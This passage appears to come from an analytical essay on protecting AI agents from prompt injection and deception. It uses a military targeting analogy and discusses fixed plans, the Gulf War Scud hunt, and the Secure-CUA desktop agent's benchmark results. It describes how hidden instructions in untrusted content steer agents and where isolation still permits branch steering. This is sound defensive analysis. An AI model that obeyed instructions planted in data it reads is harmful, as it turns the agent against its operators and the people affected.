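A fixed plan can include such a search if the planner anticipates the need for it. The plan could search public sources for the building's occupants, then stop the strike and alert an officer if the search finds an embassy, a hospital or a school. An enemy could trigger this stop by posting false claims about his own headquarters. That would waste the staff's time and perhaps lose them a target, but it couldn't make the agent propose a strike on anyone. Letting untrusted data stop a strike but never start one is safer than either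 believing or ignoring the data, provided an officer reviews the stops.

### When the target moves

A plan can also go wrong because its data was accurate when the planner wrote it and then the enemy drove away. Suppose the battery moves at random times, on average once every *T* hours. The chance that it is still where a trusted report placed it *t* hours ago is

P(still there) = e^(−*t*/*T*)

If *T* is 12 hours, the chance is about 78 per cent after three hours and 37 per cent after 12. A plan with a fixed location loses value quickly against such a target, even if the enemy doesn't know the plan exists.

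Suppose instead that fresh reports are available, but one in five is a deception and the rest are right. The trusted location is more likely to be right only while e^(−*t*/12) is above 0.8, or for about 2.7 hours. After that, the staff does better to rely on the enemy's radio traffic than on its own old map. These figures are invented, and a real enemy won't lie at a constant rate. He will save his lies for the days when they matter most, which shifts the balance back towards older or independent evidence.

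A fixed plan can use the fresh report unless the planner wrote the location into the plan or the enemy has gone somewhere that no branch covers, such as the rail yard.

Freedom to replan isn't enough against a mobile enemy either. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers, drove off and hid, and Iraq also used decoys. Coalition aircrews patrolled for the launchers and could change their plans in the air. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, found no indisputable proof that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any mobile launcher.

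### The price of protection from orders alone

False information can still reach an agent with a fixed plan, but that alone is no reason to prefer free replanning, because an agent that reads everything is exposed to both false information and hidden instructions. Isolation removes the hidden instructions and leaves deception, which military staffs have always had to deal with. The stronger objection is that isolation reduces the agent's usefulness too much for a partial defence.

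How much a fixed plan reduces task completion may depend on how much of the task the agent has to plan at once. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop agent that writes a new short program for each action. The system covers untrusted parts of the screen with labelled placeholders, so the planner sees the page's own buttons and headings but not, for example, its customer reviews. The planner then fixes which questions the program may send to a reader about the hidden material and how the program may use the answers. On 400 tasks on simulated websites, with three models and five runs each, Secure-CUA completed 53.55 per cent. An unprotected agent completed 55.12 per cent, and the design by Foerster and colleagues, which plans the whole task in advance, completed 13.17 per cent.

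That is a much smaller loss than the earlier benchmarks suggest, and it weakens the case for planning an entire task before starting. The trials included no attacks, however, so the security claim rests on the design and its assumptions. Under the principle that Choudhary and colleagues call bounded endorsement, untrusted content may supply values and choose between branches within limits the planner has already set. The design therefore permits branch steering within those limits, as other designs with branches do.

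The method also needs trusted material that the planner can look at between steps. A shopping site has plenty, because the site's developer wrote the buttons and labels. In a database of intercepts, nearly everything the planner could use to choose its next step would be in the covered part. Secure-CUA would probably lose more utility there, though nobody appears to have tested this.

The value of isolation against false information also depends on how much effort the deception takes. An injected instruction takes little effort, and the same wording may work on many agents at once. Staging a radio message takes only slightly more, so if one intercept can move the satellite, isolation has barely made the enemy's task harder. Requiring a second kind of source makes it much harder, because the enemy must also stage something at Site B. A freely replanning agent could be given the same rule,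 but hostile text might lead it to skip the second check, whereas the text can't remove that step from a fixed plan.
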